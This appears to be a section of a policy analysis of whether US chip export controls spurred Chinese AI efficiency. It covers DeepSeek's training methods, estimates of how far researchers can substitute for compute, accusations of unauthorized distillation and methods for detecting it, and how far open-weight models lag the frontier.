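Critics often say the chip controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use limited computing power more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes this argument, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites DeepSeek as an example of "countering restrictions with innovation."

The best evidence is a technique that works around a specific restriction. DeepSeek reportedly trained V3 on a few thousand H800s and reorganized how the chips shared the work to make up for their slower links. A developer with ordinary H100s would have had less reason to do this. V3 appeared in December 2024, so the response took about 26 months from the first rule.

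Chan gives other examples in his testimony. DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, and Zhipu adopted its method. Moonshot built a model that stores each parameter in only 4 bits. He writes that efficiency is more central to Chinese research than to American research "largely out of necessity," though American companies are also moving to 4-bit formats. Many of these methods mainly save compute when a model answers questions. They free chips for training but do less to reduce the compute that training requires.

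Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls toward compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little compute. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers also copied more open-source language-model projects to work on. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

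These are changes in what people worked on, and they don't measure how much compute anyone saved. ChatGPT may also explain some of these changes, since it came out the month after the first chip rule and drew researchers everywhere into language models. The comparison with American developers removes some of this effect, but Chinese developers may have had more catching up to do.

DeepSeek's efficiency is harder to judge than its reputation suggests. V3 beat Llama 3 with about a tenth of the compute, but according to Shah, the largest Llama 3.1 model is widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, while Microsoft gets 60.5 times as much. These figures don't rank engineering skill, because the measure counts training on a stronger model's output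 as efficiency and models from the same company vary enormously. Still, they don't support the idea that restricted developers are exceptionally efficient.

A later model, V3.2-Exp, is better evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency. Released in September 2025, it scored about 66 on the index that MIRI used, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than 1% of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the section on weaker chips. A foreign data center may provide Chinese customers with up to 758 H100s without triggering the new license requirement, and a cluster of that size could produce nearly twice V3.2-Exp's compute in 8.6 months. However, only two models in MIRI's data had reached a score of 65, and the data exclude many American models because their developers don't publish enough about their compute.

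Other explanations for the Chinese gains are just as plausible as the chip controls. The whole industry became more efficient over the same years, and Chinese start-ups had less money as well as fewer chips. Some of the apparent efficiency may come from copying American models, or from smuggled and rented chips that outsiders don't count.

A proper test would compare how fast restricted and unrestricted developers improved before and after a rule. DeepSeek's record can't be used for this because it only starts in 2023. Mertens and colleagues estimate one average level of efficiency per company, which can't show change over time. The controls very likely influenced which techniques Chinese developers worked on, but nobody has shown that they raised the overall rate of progress.

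Unrestricted rivals could stay ahead by using the same methods, which DeepSeek publishes in detailed technical reports. Methods for coping with slow links are an exception because they are of little use to developers with fast ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past progress benefited developers with more compute the most, which would widen the gap.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

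Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better methods, so a chip limit could slow discovery as well as training. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, estimates how easily additional researchers can replace research compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The first specification compares amounts of compute. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. Firms do this when one input can easily replace the other, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58. If compute and researchers have equal weights in the production function, a company that lost half its research compute could make up for the loss with about 62% more researchers.

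The second specification counts experiments and assumes that a useful experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that the price of an experiment rose faster than salaries, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

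It is impossible to tell from the data which specification is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, although the second specification is meant to measure how companies respond when that number changes. The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's final runs used only about 12% of its research computing, which implies that its other research used about seven times as much compute as those runs.

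The truth is probably somewhere between the two results. Good researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues show that small experiments can miss the most valuable improvements. A developer that only wants to catch up needs fewer experiments of its own, because others have already found what works.

### What distillation saves

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model, the teacher, many questions and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Training the student therefore took about 33 times less compute than training the teacher, though someone still had to train the teacher first. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), students gain more when the teacher is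 a reasoning model.

Distillation may explain part of the difference between the estimates in the table. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, while MIRI's figures for catching up include any benefit from distillation.

Distillation helps a developer follow the leaders but does little to help it overtake them, since the teacher model can only pass on what it can already do. The developer still has to pre-train a capable student model. Chan argues that distillation improves models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations that American researchers recognize.

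American developers have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Google reported a rise in such attempts, not only from China, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, collected these claims in a 2026 report and called the practice "industrial-scale fraud."

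Sixteen million exchanges is a small dataset by the standards of pre-training. If each answer had 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total would be 32 billion tokens, while developers now train on trillions. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost only $320,000. Distillation on this scale could teach a model to reason through problems or write code, but it could not replace pre-training.

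The accusations rest mainly on the American companies' own account records, and these companies compete with the developers they accuse. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek's R1 model resembled its own models in phrasing and reasoning structure. This resemblance is weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by OpenAI's models, and any model trained on web pages will pick some of it up. Chan, testifying to the same committee in April 2026, accepted that the campaigns were serious but said they did not fully explain Chinese progress.

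Independent checks are at an early stage. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, trains comparison models and uses them to test statistically whether a suspect model learned from a given teacher. It detected every distilled model with no false positives. But an investigator needs to know some of the suspect's training data and how the suspect was trained, so that the comparison models can be trained the same way. An outsider is unlikely to know either for a commercial model. Watermarks, detectable patterns that a teacher's owner adds to its answers, don't require this knowledge but work only for answers marked in advance.

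### How far open-weight models lag behind

However a developer improves its models, the gains should show up in how far they are behind the best. Open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone can download and run them, and many Chinese developers release theirs this way. In April 2026, Chan estimated that the top Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the American frontier.

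A difference in scores can be converted into a time lag if the rate of progress is known. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year, so a model 0.2 points behind is about four months behind. Raw test scores are less reliable for measuring lag. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that the gap between open and closed models shrank from 8% to 1.7% on some tests, but gaps also shrink when both models are close to a perfect score.

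The same lag can have different causes. A restricted developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be eight months behind if the compute requirement fell 32-fold each year. For a developer with a third of the leader's compute to be eight months behind, the requirement would have to fall 5-fold each year, and for one with half, about 3-fold. Smuggled and rented chips reduce the difference in compute, while distillation and published research help the developer catch up faster, and the lag alone cannot show how much each contributes. It also cannot show how large the lag would have been without the chip controls.

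Release decisions also distort the measured lag. If American companies keep their best models private, the lag looks shorter than it is. Measuring only official releases can make the lag look too long, because other developers keep improving open models after publication. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and that small models gained the most.

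Chinese policy could soon change the measure too. Graylin cites news reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most capable ones. If Beijing tightens the controls, open-weight models could fall further behind even as the models that Chinese developers keep within China catch up.
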